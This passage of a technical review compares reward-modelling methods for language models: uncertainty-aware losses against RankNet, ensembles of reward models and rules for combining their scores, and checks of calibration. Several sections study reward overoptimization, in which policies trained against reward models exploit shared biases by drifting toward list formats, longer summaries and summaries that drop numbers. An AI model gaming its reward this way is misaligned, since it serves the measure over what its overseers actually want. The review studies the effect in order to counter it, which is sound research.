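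Sun and colleagues' published table gives a single Bradley–Terry result, although their ensemble contained five separately trained Bradley–Terry models. The individual scores of those models would show how much results vary between training runs. If they ranged from 82 to 84.5 percent, PURM's 84.2 would be unremarkable, but if all five were within 0.3 points of 82.9, the gain would be hard to dismiss.

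The log losses matter more here than the accuracies, because a method that deals with doubtful labels should produce better probabilities. The overall improvement from 0.492 to 0.468 raises the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct answer from about 61 to 63 percent. If a Bradley–Terry model's margins are slightly too large throughout, dividing them all by one constant chosen on separate data could achieve a similar improvement without any variance estimates. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model adjusted this way.

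In the Chat Hard category, both models ranked about half of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Predicting close to 50 percent for every pair would have given a log loss near 0.69. PURM's loss was 1.020, barely below the ordinary model's 1.040, so it assigned high probabilities to the wrong responses in many of these pairs. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues computed the probabilities from the means alone, as their description of the evaluation as "without involving uncertainty" suggests. In that case, the losses don't show whether PURM's variance was large on the pairs it got wrong. If they did include the variance, it was far too small on those pairs.

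It is also unclear which loss produced these results. If the experiments used the published code, which averages the logs, they compared RankNet with a version of RankNet that adds noise of a learned size to the margin. The gain might then come from the noise, which can slightly reduce overfitting, rather than from representing disagreement.

### The Thurstone version against soft and hard labels

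The comparisons for HPSv3 and PURM leave out the simplest alternative to a variance output, RankNet trained on vote shares. Fang and colleagues included it when they trained Llama models of three sizes on datasets with several votes per pair. They compared Bradley–Terry with soft labels, Bradley–Terry with the majority's choice as a hard label, and Thurstone's Gaussian model with soft labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for eight of their settings.

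| Training comparisons and model size | Bradley–Terry, hard labels | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Gaussian, soft labels | Gaussian minus soft-label Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | +3.4 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | −3.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | −3.4 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | −0.7 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 75.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | +1.5 |
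| HelpSteer3, 3B | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | −0.7 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 69.0% | 72.6% | 78.3% | +5.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 85.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.1 |

The Gaussian model won four settings and lost four. Its average over all eight was 71.4 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for soft-label Bradley–Terry and 71.7 percent for hard labels. On PPE-P, the test based on human preferences, the Gaussian model averaged 58.5 percent and soft-label Bradley–Terry 58.8 percent. Differences in individual settings on RewardBench were often several points in either direction, as expected from single training runs on 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

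The two largest models did better with a variance, and HPSv3 and PURM, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, are similar in size to them. A larger network might be better at recognizing which answers people disagree about. The evidence for this is slight, since it comes from only two runs, and the same two models gained just 0.5 and 0.0 points on PPE-P.

The choice of label made a clearer difference to the probabilities than the variance did. Across the six settings with 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the average log loss on RewardBench was 0.87 with hard labels, 0.64 with soft labels, and 0.67 with the Gaussian model and soft labels. Replacing majority labels with vote shares therefore removed much of the overconfidence, and adding a variance brought no further improvement on average. However, hard labels did slightly better than soft ones for the small model trained on HelpSteer2, and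 the Gaussian model had the lowest loss of the three versions in both 8-billion-parameter settings.

Researchers who trained a Gaussian model on vote shares and an ordinary model on majority labels would probably find that the Gaussian model was better calibrated. They could easily credit the variance for an improvement that came from the labels.

Fang and colleagues see the near-tie between the Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models as support for their view that the model needs extra labels because comparisons alone don't identify the variance. But the ambiguity they prove doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, so it can't directly explain the near-tie. A simpler explanation is that these datasets contain little information that a variance can represent and a margin can't, particularly when most answers appear in only one comparison.

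The result doesn't necessarily transfer to PURM and HPSv3, whose sigmoid penalizes confident mistakes less than Thurstone's formula does. With Thurstone's formula, part of any benefit from the variance could therefore come from offsetting the heavier penalty. A version of PURM trained on the same vote shares would avoid this problem.

According to Fang and colleagues, Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, briefly discusses the identifiability problem and similarly finds that Gaussian reward models perform about as well as Bradley–Terry.

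### Projects that adopted the loss

Three image-editing projects use the uncertainty-aware loss and have published ablations, in which researchers change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. None of these ablations replaces the loss with RankNet.

Wu and colleagues come closest to this comparison with EditReward, where they compare two losses. The alternative loss is regression on the annotators' ratings. It adds the predicted means for instruction following and visual quality, and penalises the squared distance between that sum and a transformed sum of the two ratings. The table compares the results with those of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, before any reward training.

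| Test | Before reward training | Regression on ratings | Uncertainty-aware ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, accuracy | 40.5% | 49.6% | 64.0% |
| AURORA-Bench, accuracy | 38.6% | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| ImagenHub, rank correlation | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| EditReward-Bench, accuracy | 29.8% | 22.7% | 36.8% |

Learning from comparisons beat regression here by 14 points on GenAI-Bench and 17 on AURORA-Bench. But RankNet also learns from comparisons and might have produced the full gain. The regression model was also a weak baseline. It did worse than the model it started from on two of the four tests, which suggests that something in its training went wrong or needed more tuning.

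Huang and colleagues kept EditReward's ranking loss for R²LR and studied the labels instead. Their ablation gives indirect evidence of how well the loss works with bad labels. All versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same kind of Gaussian output, but they differed in how the automatic ratings were processed before training.

| Treatment of the automatic ratings | Accuracy on pairs without human ties |
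|---|---|
| None | 71.6% |
| Correct systematic bias | 75.6% |
| Correct bias and drop the least reliable ratings | 76.3% |
| Correct bias and rate the least reliable cases again before dropping any | 77.2% |

Repairing the labels before training added 5.6 points, more than twice the largest gain in the HPSv3 comparison, so the loss does not neutralize label errors by itself. Most of the gain came from correcting bias, such as a rating model that consistently marks one kind of edit too low. A variance can't correct such bias, because it only spreads the score around its mean without moving the mean. The loss in R²LR also averages the logs, and a version that takes the log of the average might have handled the random errors somewhat better.

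Yang and colleagues used the HPSv3 ranking loss in Joint Reward Modeling, a system that learns to write critiques as well as rank images. In their ablations, training with plain captions instead of critiques raised accuracy on the image-editing benchmark to 82.3 percent, about half the improvement that real critiques gave. Shuffling the critiques so that each described the wrong edit lowered accuracy to 68.3 percent, well below the result with ranking alone, which shows that not just any additional text helps. All of these tests used the same ranking loss, so they don't show what it contributed.

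All three projects therefore rely on earlier evidence for their choice of loss, and for images that evidence is the single pair of runs in HPSv3. Later projects' use of the loss suggests that it trains without serious trouble, but it is not further evidence that the loss beats RankNet.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the direct comparisons and the three projects that lack one. For the Thurstone experiments, the RewardBench accuracies are averages over the datasets at each model size.

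| Experiment | Network | Test | RankNet | With a variance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% | +0.7 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% | +2.2 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% | +0.6 |
| PURM | Llama 3.1, 8B | RewardBench | 82.9% | 84.2% | +1.3 |
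| Thurstone form, soft labels, four datasets | Llama 3.2, 1B | RewardBench | 64.3% | 63.3% | −1.0 |
| Thurstone form, soft labels, two datasets | Llama 3.2, 3B | RewardBench | 75.6% | 76.0% | +0.4 |
| Thurstone form, soft labels, two datasets | Llama 3.1, 8B | RewardBench | 79.9% | 83.3% | +3.4 |
| Frick's thesis | Gaussian reward model | | | | about equal |
| EditReward | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | | no RankNet version | | |
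| R²LR | Qwen3-VL, 8B | | no RankNet version | | |
| Joint Reward Modeling | vision-language model | | no RankNet version | | |

The best estimate from these numbers is that the uncertainty-aware loss raises accuracy by about one point for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but there is a real possibility that the true gain is zero. Nothing in the table suggests that the loss does serious harm at that size. A developer who already has a working RankNet model has little reason to expect much from switching, and would probably gain more from better labels, a stronger starting model or more varied data. Switching makes more sense if the developer also wants to use the variance later to select answers or train a policy.

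### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would need repeated runs, labels with a known amount of noise, and RankNet trained on vote shares as a baseline. It should also test six versions of the same reward model, which would separate the explanations that the published comparisons leave open.

| Version | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| RankNet, one vote per pair | The ordinary method, for reference |
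| RankNet, vote shares | Soft labels are enough |
| RankNet, label smoothing | Limiting the margins is enough |
| RankNet, random noise of a fixed size added to the margin | Noise during training is enough |
| Uncertainty-aware loss, one vote per pair | A learned variance makes up for having only one vote |
| Uncertainty-aware loss, vote shares | A learned variance helps even when the vote share is known |

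Both uncertainty-aware versions should take the log of the average probability.

For the first stage, a gold reward model could stand in for human judgment, so that the experimenter knows the true score of every answer. With eight answers per prompt and a comparison of every possible pair, there would be 28 pairs per prompt, enough repetition for the votes to carry information about the variance of each answer. The experimenter would then create votes under three conditions:

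- The gold scores determine the vote probabilities through the sigmoid, with no further noise.
- A random 20 percent of all votes are reversed.
- A fifth of the answers have scores that vary from voter to voter along a normal distribution, while the rest have fixed scores.

Random reversals make every answer equally unreliable, so RankNet can fit them by narrowing its margins, and learning a separate variance for each answer adds little. The last condition matches PURM's assumptions exactly, so the uncertainty-aware loss is most likely to beat RankNet there. If it has an advantage only in that condition, the learned variance is probably responsible. An equal advantage under random reversals would suggest that the loss reduces overfitting in general, which smoothing or added noise might do just as well. If the loss doesn't beat RankNet even when its assumptions hold, it is unlikely to do so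 on real votes. Sun and colleagues have already trained PURM on data with a growing share of reversed labels, but their published figure shows its uncertainty and not its ranking accuracy.

The experiment should compare the versions with the same total number of votes as well as with the same pairs, because vote shares require several votes per pair. Ten votes on each of 2,000 pairs add up to the same total as one vote on each of 20,000 pairs, but the larger set covers many more answers. Even if soft labels do better on the same pairs, the uncertainty-aware loss could be worth using if it does better with the same total number of votes, spread one per pair.

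The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each version has k runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is:

standard error = √(2 / k)

With five runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.63 points, so a gain of 1.3 points like PURM's would be about two standard errors. A gain of 0.6 points, as on HPDv3, would need about 23 runs per version to reach the same threshold. Testing six versions under three noise conditions, with five runs each, takes 90 training runs, which is realistic for a model of one to three billion parameters. Liu and colleagues repeated each setting five times with models of that size when they tested ordinal feedback. The experimenter could then repeat the two or three most informative versions with a model of 8 billion parameters,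 since the published gains come from models of about that size.

Each version should get its own learning rate and number of passes, chosen with the same amount of searching, because settings that suit one loss may hurt another. The test should include accuracy against the gold model's true order and log loss against the true vote shares. Accuracy alone could miss a benefit, since modelling the variance can improve the predicted probabilities without changing the order of the answers. Before measuring log loss, the experimenter should multiply each model's predicted log-odds by a single constant fitted on separate pairs. This removes any advantage that comes only from being less confident about everything.

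The second stage would repeat the comparison on human votes without filtering out contested pairs. The raw annotations behind HPDv3 would suit this well because every pair has at least nine votes. Results for unanimous, 7–2 and 5–4 pairs should appear separately, because the loss is supposed to help on the contested ones.

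## Building and combining an ensemble of reward models

The other remedy for unreliable scores is an ensemble of reward models, whose disagreement is meant to reveal model uncertainty. Averaging five RankNet models did slightly better than PURM on RewardBench but took five times the compute. How well an ensemble works depends on how its members differ and how their scores are combined.

### What differs between the members

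Two reward models with the same starting weights, data and data order would give the same scores, so the members of an ensemble have to differ in some way. The table lists the usual options.

| What varies | What each member needs | Passes through the large network to score one answer with five members |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Its own pretraining and fine-tuning | 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Its own fine-tuning | 5 |
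| Data sample | Its own fine-tuning on resampled comparisons | 5 |
| Low-rank adapters | A small set of added weights | 5 |
| Final heads | A new last layer | 1 |

The pretraining seed determines a language model's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. Of the options for building an ensemble, varying this seed takes by far the most compute. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and released all 15.

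Varying only the fine-tuning seed takes much less compute than pretraining each member separately, because all members start from one pretrained model. They differ in the random initial weights of the new scoring layer and in the order of the training comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built their ensembles this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

A developer can also train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the original comparisons until it is as large as the original dataset. Each sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct comparisons. The members' disagreement shows how much the scores depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, but each member trains on less data. For that reason, Coste and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset.

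Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, each ensemble member adds 131,072 new weights instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but each member still needs its own pass through the network because its adapter changes the network's internal calculations.

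Separate heads on one shared network take the least compute, but they may hardly differ. If the network is frozen, the RankNet loss is a convex function of a linear head's weights. Adding a little weight decay gives it a single minimum, so heads trained on the same data converge to the same weights whatever their starting weights. For small multi-layer heads, *RewardUQ* describes a remedy that penalizes each head's distance from its own random starting weights. The heads still agree where the comparisons determine a score, because the ranking loss outweighs the penalty, but they keep their random differences elsewhere, as an ensemble should.

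### Three ways to combine the scores

If k members give an output the scores r₁ to r_k, the three common rules are:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance, where variance = average of (rᵢ − mean)²

Coste and colleagues call the second rule worst-case optimization and the third uncertainty-weighted optimization. The developer chooses λ.

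Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Answer A is detailed and confident but recommends bleach, which ruins wool. Answer B says only to blot the stain and call a cleaner. Answer C gives a sound method at some length. The table shows the scores from five ensemble members, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
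| A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | **6.6** | 1 | 7.84 | 2.68 |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.2 | **4** | 0.16 | 4.12 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.4 | 3 | 1.44 | **4.68** |

The mean picks A, the minimum picks B and the penalised mean picks C. The fifth member was right to give A a low score because of the bleach, so picking A was a bad mistake. But the fifth member also gave C a low score, perhaps because it underrates long answers, so the minimum rejected a good answer.

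The result also depends on λ. In this example, A has the highest penalised mean if λ is below 0.19, and B does if λ is above 0.94. A value that works for one ensemble may not work for another whose scores are on a different scale, because doubling all the scores doubles the means but quadruples the variances. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

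If every reward model in the ensemble scores one answer above another, the mean and the minimum of their scores always preserve that order. A variance penalty can reverse it, which becomes a serious problem when the models' scores have different zero points.

### The offset trap

The RankNet loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so it can differ between ensemble members. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both margins are 2, so the two members predict the same preference with the same strength. But the variance of the scores is 25 for each answer, and a developer who looked only at the variance would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was very uncertain about both answers.

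The mean rule is unaffected because the average margin is still 2. The minimum rule takes both scores from the first member, and nearly always will, because the second member's scores are ten points higher. Under the minimum rule, the second member therefore adds expense but almost never affects the result.

The variance penalty can do worse. Suppose the members score answers X and Y as follows, again with λ = 0.5:

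| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Variance | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 13 | 8 | 25 | −4.5 |
| Y | 2 | 11 | 6.5 | 20.25 | −3.6 |
| X, offset removed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, offset removed | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 |

Both members prefer X, but the penalised mean picks Y. Subtracting 10 from the second member's scores, which changes none of its preferences, makes the penalised mean pick X.

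Offsets can be large in practice. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores, which run from 1 to 20, on RewardBench. They measured the variance across models of the preferred answer's score and of the margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

| RewardBench category | Mean variance, score | Mean variance, margin | Median variance, score | Median variance, margin |
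|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' errors on the two answers were independent and equally large, the margin would have twice the variance of a single score. Its variance was much lower than that in every category, so most of the variation was common to both answers. On Reasoning, the models almost agree on the margins even though their raw scores differ greatly. They still disagree somewhat on Chat, where the margin has a variance of 2.37, or a standard deviation of about 1.5.

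Eisenstein and colleagues prevent the problem during training by adding a centring term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + η (r_preferred + r_rejected)²

The added term is lowest when the two scores sum to zero, which turns both (3, 1) and (13, 11) into (1, −1). They set η to 0.01. A small value is sensible because an answer that appears in several pairs can't be centred in all of them, and a strong penalty would also shrink the margins. Their paper writes the objective to be maximised but adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would reward large sums. *RewardUQ* writes the objective as a loss to minimise and has the correct sign.

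If the members are already trained, a developer can take each member's average score over a set of answers to the same prompt and subtract it from that member's scores. Best-of-n sampling already produces such a set. Models trained on ratings of single outputs don't need this correction, because the rating scale fixes the zero point.

### Early success with conservative rules

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles reduce overoptimization, using the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them.

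In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all beat the average single model. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels and 75 percent higher with reversed ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale places zero, so the way the gold score changes with n is better evidence. With reversed labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the penalised mean.

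During policy training, using the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean score reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The variance between members helps explain the difference between the rules. With reversed labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold during policy training under the mean rule but only about 20 percent under the penalised mean. The mean rule evidently let the policy move towards answers the members disagreed on, where a few very high scores can raise the average.

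Adding a fourth member to the ensemble noticeably improved results, but a fifth added little. Ensembles also helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. However, Coste and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, which gives each member more chance to memorize reversed labels. Averaging may have removed errors that a single model trained for one pass would have made less often.

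### Members that share their errors

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference labels. For each model size and task, they fine-tuned five pretrained T5 models five times each, which gave 25 reward models. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and making news summaries factually consistent. For the news summaries, they trained on labels for single examples instead of comparisons.

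The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 percent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent if they did not. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how similarly two reward models will behave under optimization.

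The next table shows how often the selected output beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble had five members, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant answers.

| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
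| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

With the mean rule, varying the fine-tuning seed added 1.4 to 2.6 points over a single model, and varying the pretraining seed added 2.5 to 5.8. The mean was the best rule in five of the six rows. The exception was the smallest model on summaries, which fits the finding of Coste and colleagues that conservative rules helped their 44-million-parameter models. They also ran best-of-n with 12,500 answers instead of 64, which gives a single bad member more chances to distort the choice of answer.

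A larger single model is often a better use of the same resources than an ensemble. A single model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total. When both were one size larger, they nearly tied on summaries, and the ensemble did better on assistant answers.

Policy training shows the limits of ensembles more clearly. The table gives the average score that the larger T5 model assigns to assistant answers after the policy is trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. A smaller penalty weight lets the policy move further from its starting point.

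| Penalty weight | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble with different pretraining seeds withstood more optimization, but its score also fell eventually. Scores from the larger T5 model may make these results look better than they are, since it was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, as the judge, the ensembles still did better than single models, but this evaluation showed overoptimization in more of the policies.

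All ensemble members shared some errors. About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list format, but this rose to about 50 percent in the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the policy was trained for factual consistency, its news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. No combination rule can prevent this, because when all members overrate lists, the minimum score is too high and the variance is low.

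A simple model separates what averaging removes from what it leaves behind. Suppose each member's error is a shared bias b plus an independent error with standard deviation τ. The mean of n members then has an expected squared error of:

b² + τ²/n

If b and τ are both 1, the typical error is 1.41 for one member and 1.10 for five, and adding more members cannot bring it below 1. Disagreement between members depends only on τ, so the ensemble would look just as reliable if b were 10.

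*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for trained policies. Suppose the ensemble's n members are independent draws from the same training process and their scores are bounded. As n grows, the true reward of a policy optimized against the members' mean score approaches that of a policy optimized against the process's average reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members. Any bias in that average model carries over to the policy. The constant in the bound can also grow exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens, so the guarantee is weakest under heavy optimization.

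This also explains why different pretraining seeds help. When all members start from one pretrained model, they share its quirks, whereas separate pretraining turns some of those quirks into independent errors that averaging can reduce. Tendencies learned from the comparisons, such as a slight bias toward longer summaries, remain in every member. Coste and colleagues would not have counted these as errors, because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. This may be one reason their ensembles looked so effective.

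A developer today could get more varied ensemble members without pretraining by starting from published language models of different families, such as Llama and Qwen. These models differ in architecture and training text as well as in seed. The resulting reward models would still share the biases of the preference data.

### Cheaper ensembles and weaker penalties

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter network, trained them together, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A policy trained against this model ended with a gold score similar to that of a policy trained against three separate reward models, and the heads needed one pass through the data instead of three. In the same test, a policy trained against a single reward model overoptimized.

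The result makes shared networks attractive, but Ahmed and colleagues compared them with a full ensemble of only three members. They stopped at three on the grounds that earlier work had found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth. The heads of a shared network also all use the same internal representation of an answer, so they can't correct for information that the network has failed to extract.

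The choice of the minimum matters here because the mean of several linear heads equals one linear head with averaged weights, so a single head could produce the same scores as the mean rule.

Weight averaging extends this idea to the whole network. The developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single model, as Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024. Scoring then takes no more compute than with one model, but without separate scores to compare, the developer loses the uncertainty estimate. The models must also start from the same pretrained model, because corresponding weights in separately pretrained networks may not serve the same function. Weight averaging therefore can't use the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in the T5 experiments.

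Later evidence for the penalised mean is also weaker. Banerjee and colleagues tested it with λ = 0.1 and an ensemble of twenty reward models, and measured the probability that a policy would end up worse than its starting model. Across two language models and five limits on how far the policy could move, the penalty changed this probability by at most 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. With the largest limit, the 7-billion-parameter policy still had a 62 percent chance of ending up worse. This may be partly due to offsets, because if most of the variance is common to all answers to a prompt, the penalty subtracts nearly the same amount from each and has little effect on which one the policy learns to give.

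### Ensembles of mean-variance models

An ensemble can also consist of mean-variance reward models. Lou and colleagues built one, URME, from three copies of their URM model that differ in random seed, initial head weights, and data order.

In principle, such an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If member i predicts mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, the total variance is:

total variance = average of sᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

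The first term estimates label uncertainty and the second estimates model uncertainty. Three members that all predict a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 have a total variance of 4, all of it from the first term. If they predict means of 0, 2 and 4 with standard deviations of 0.5, the total is 2.9, and nearly all of it comes from their disagreement. More training data might help in the second case but not in the first.

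Lou and colleagues use two simpler measures: the largest gap between any two members' rewards and the largest variance that any member predicts. They then discard or penalise answers with high values. Selecting answers with URME improved a chatbot's win rate as n grew, but so did selecting them with a single URM. Their experiments on training a policy used the single model, so they provide no evidence that the ensemble improves training.

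URME learns from ratings, which give all members the same scale. Training on comparisons in Thurstone's form does not fix a scale, so members trained this way can differ in scale as well as offset. Centring the scores removes only the offsets, so the developer would have to put the members on a common scale before averaging their variances.

### Why an ensemble can miss label noise

Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer A to B, and the training data contains 1,000 votes on such pairs. The RankNet loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, which corresponds to the correct probability of 70 percent, and every well-trained member will end up near that margin. The ensemble variance will be low even though 30 percent of the votes favored B, so low variance doesn't show that annotators agree.

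Random labeling mistakes can disappear in the same way. If everyone prefers A but 25 percent of the labels are reversed, the best margin for every member drops to ln 3, or about 1.10.

With few votes, members trained on the same data can agree on a wrong probability. If people are evenly split but the first ten votes happen to go 7–3, every member learns a margin of 0.85 instead of zero. Training each member on a bootstrap sample would reveal the problem, because their margins would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With 1,000 votes the standard deviation falls to 0.07, even though the annotators still disagree just as much.

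Label noise can still increase ensemble variance. Coste and colleagues found much higher variance between members at the start of policy training when they had reversed a quarter of the labels. Each pair had only one label, and after five passes through the data the members had probably memorized some of the false labels and generalized from them in different ways. The extra variance therefore depends on the amount of data and the length of training, and does not directly measure how much the labels conflict.

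The members' predicted probabilities are more informative than the variance alone. If all five members give A a 50 percent chance, they predict a close vote, whether because annotators are indifferent or because they really disagree. If some members give A 95 percent and others 5 percent, the average can also be about 50 percent, but the members disagree about the pair, and more comparisons of that kind could settle which are right.

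## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

Developers can rely on predicted variance or ensemble disagreement only if it is large where the scores are unreliable. Training does not guarantee this, so developers need to check the estimates on held-out data. Every check should include an ordinary RankNet model as a baseline, because its margin already measures doubt and a more elaborate estimate has to do better than that margin.

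### Calibration of the predicted probabilities

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with what annotators chose:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average prediction|

Suppose a model has predicted 100 pairs, each with one vote.

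| Predicted probability for the favoured answer | Pairs | Average prediction | Annotators chose the favoured answer | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–67% | 40 | 58% | 22 of 40 (55%) | 3 | 1.2 |
| 67–83% | 30 | 75% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 5 | 1.5 |
| 83–100% | 30 | 94% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 | 4.2 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.069, and most of it comes from the pairs the model is most confident about. *RewardUQ* includes every pair in both orders so that the result does not depend on which answer comes first.

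A poor model can have a low ECE. Predicting 50 percent for every pair gives an ECE of zero but doesn't rank the responses. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the pairs in a bin split 90–10 and the other half 50–50, predicting 70 percent for all of them gives that bin a calibration error of zero.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote (1 or 0), penalizes both failures. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. Fang and colleagues report Brier scores for their 3-billion-parameter models. On RewardBench, adding a variance to a soft-label model improved the score from 0.209 to 0.201 after training on MultiPref, and from 0.169 to 0.168 after training on HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, the HelpSteer3 models scored 0.267 without a variance and 0.264 with one. Both scores are worse than always predicting 50 percent,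 although the models ranked about 60 percent of the pairs correctly.

Rescaling the margins often repairs this kind of overconfidence. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations with chatbots and converts its margins to probabilities with σ(a × margin + b). With a and b fitted on half of a test set, the ECE on the other half was 2.76 percent. Because that figure is for rescaled probabilities, a RankNet baseline should be rescaled the same way. The baseline may need little rescaling. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that their models' predictions of which summary people would prefer were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with more data and larger models.

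### Which labels to test against

Measuring calibration against majority labels can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Suppose annotators split 7–3 on every pair in a test set, and a model assigns a 99 percent probability to the majority's choice each time. Its predictions are off by 1 point when compared with the majority labels, but by 29 points when compared with the individual votes, since only 70 percent of those favor the majority's choice.

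In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with a small classifier. In their artificial data, annotators agreed on two groups of points and split 70–30 on a third. The researchers divided the classifier's raw outputs by 0.62, a constant chosen to fit the majority labels, which made the predictions more extreme. ECE against those labels fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but ECE against labels drawn from the real split rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent.

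Tao and colleagues found that, on their real and simulated benchmarks, rescaling with one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as rescaling with the full distribution of labels. A preference dataset with a single vote per pair is therefore suitable for testing calibration, but one with only majority labels is not.

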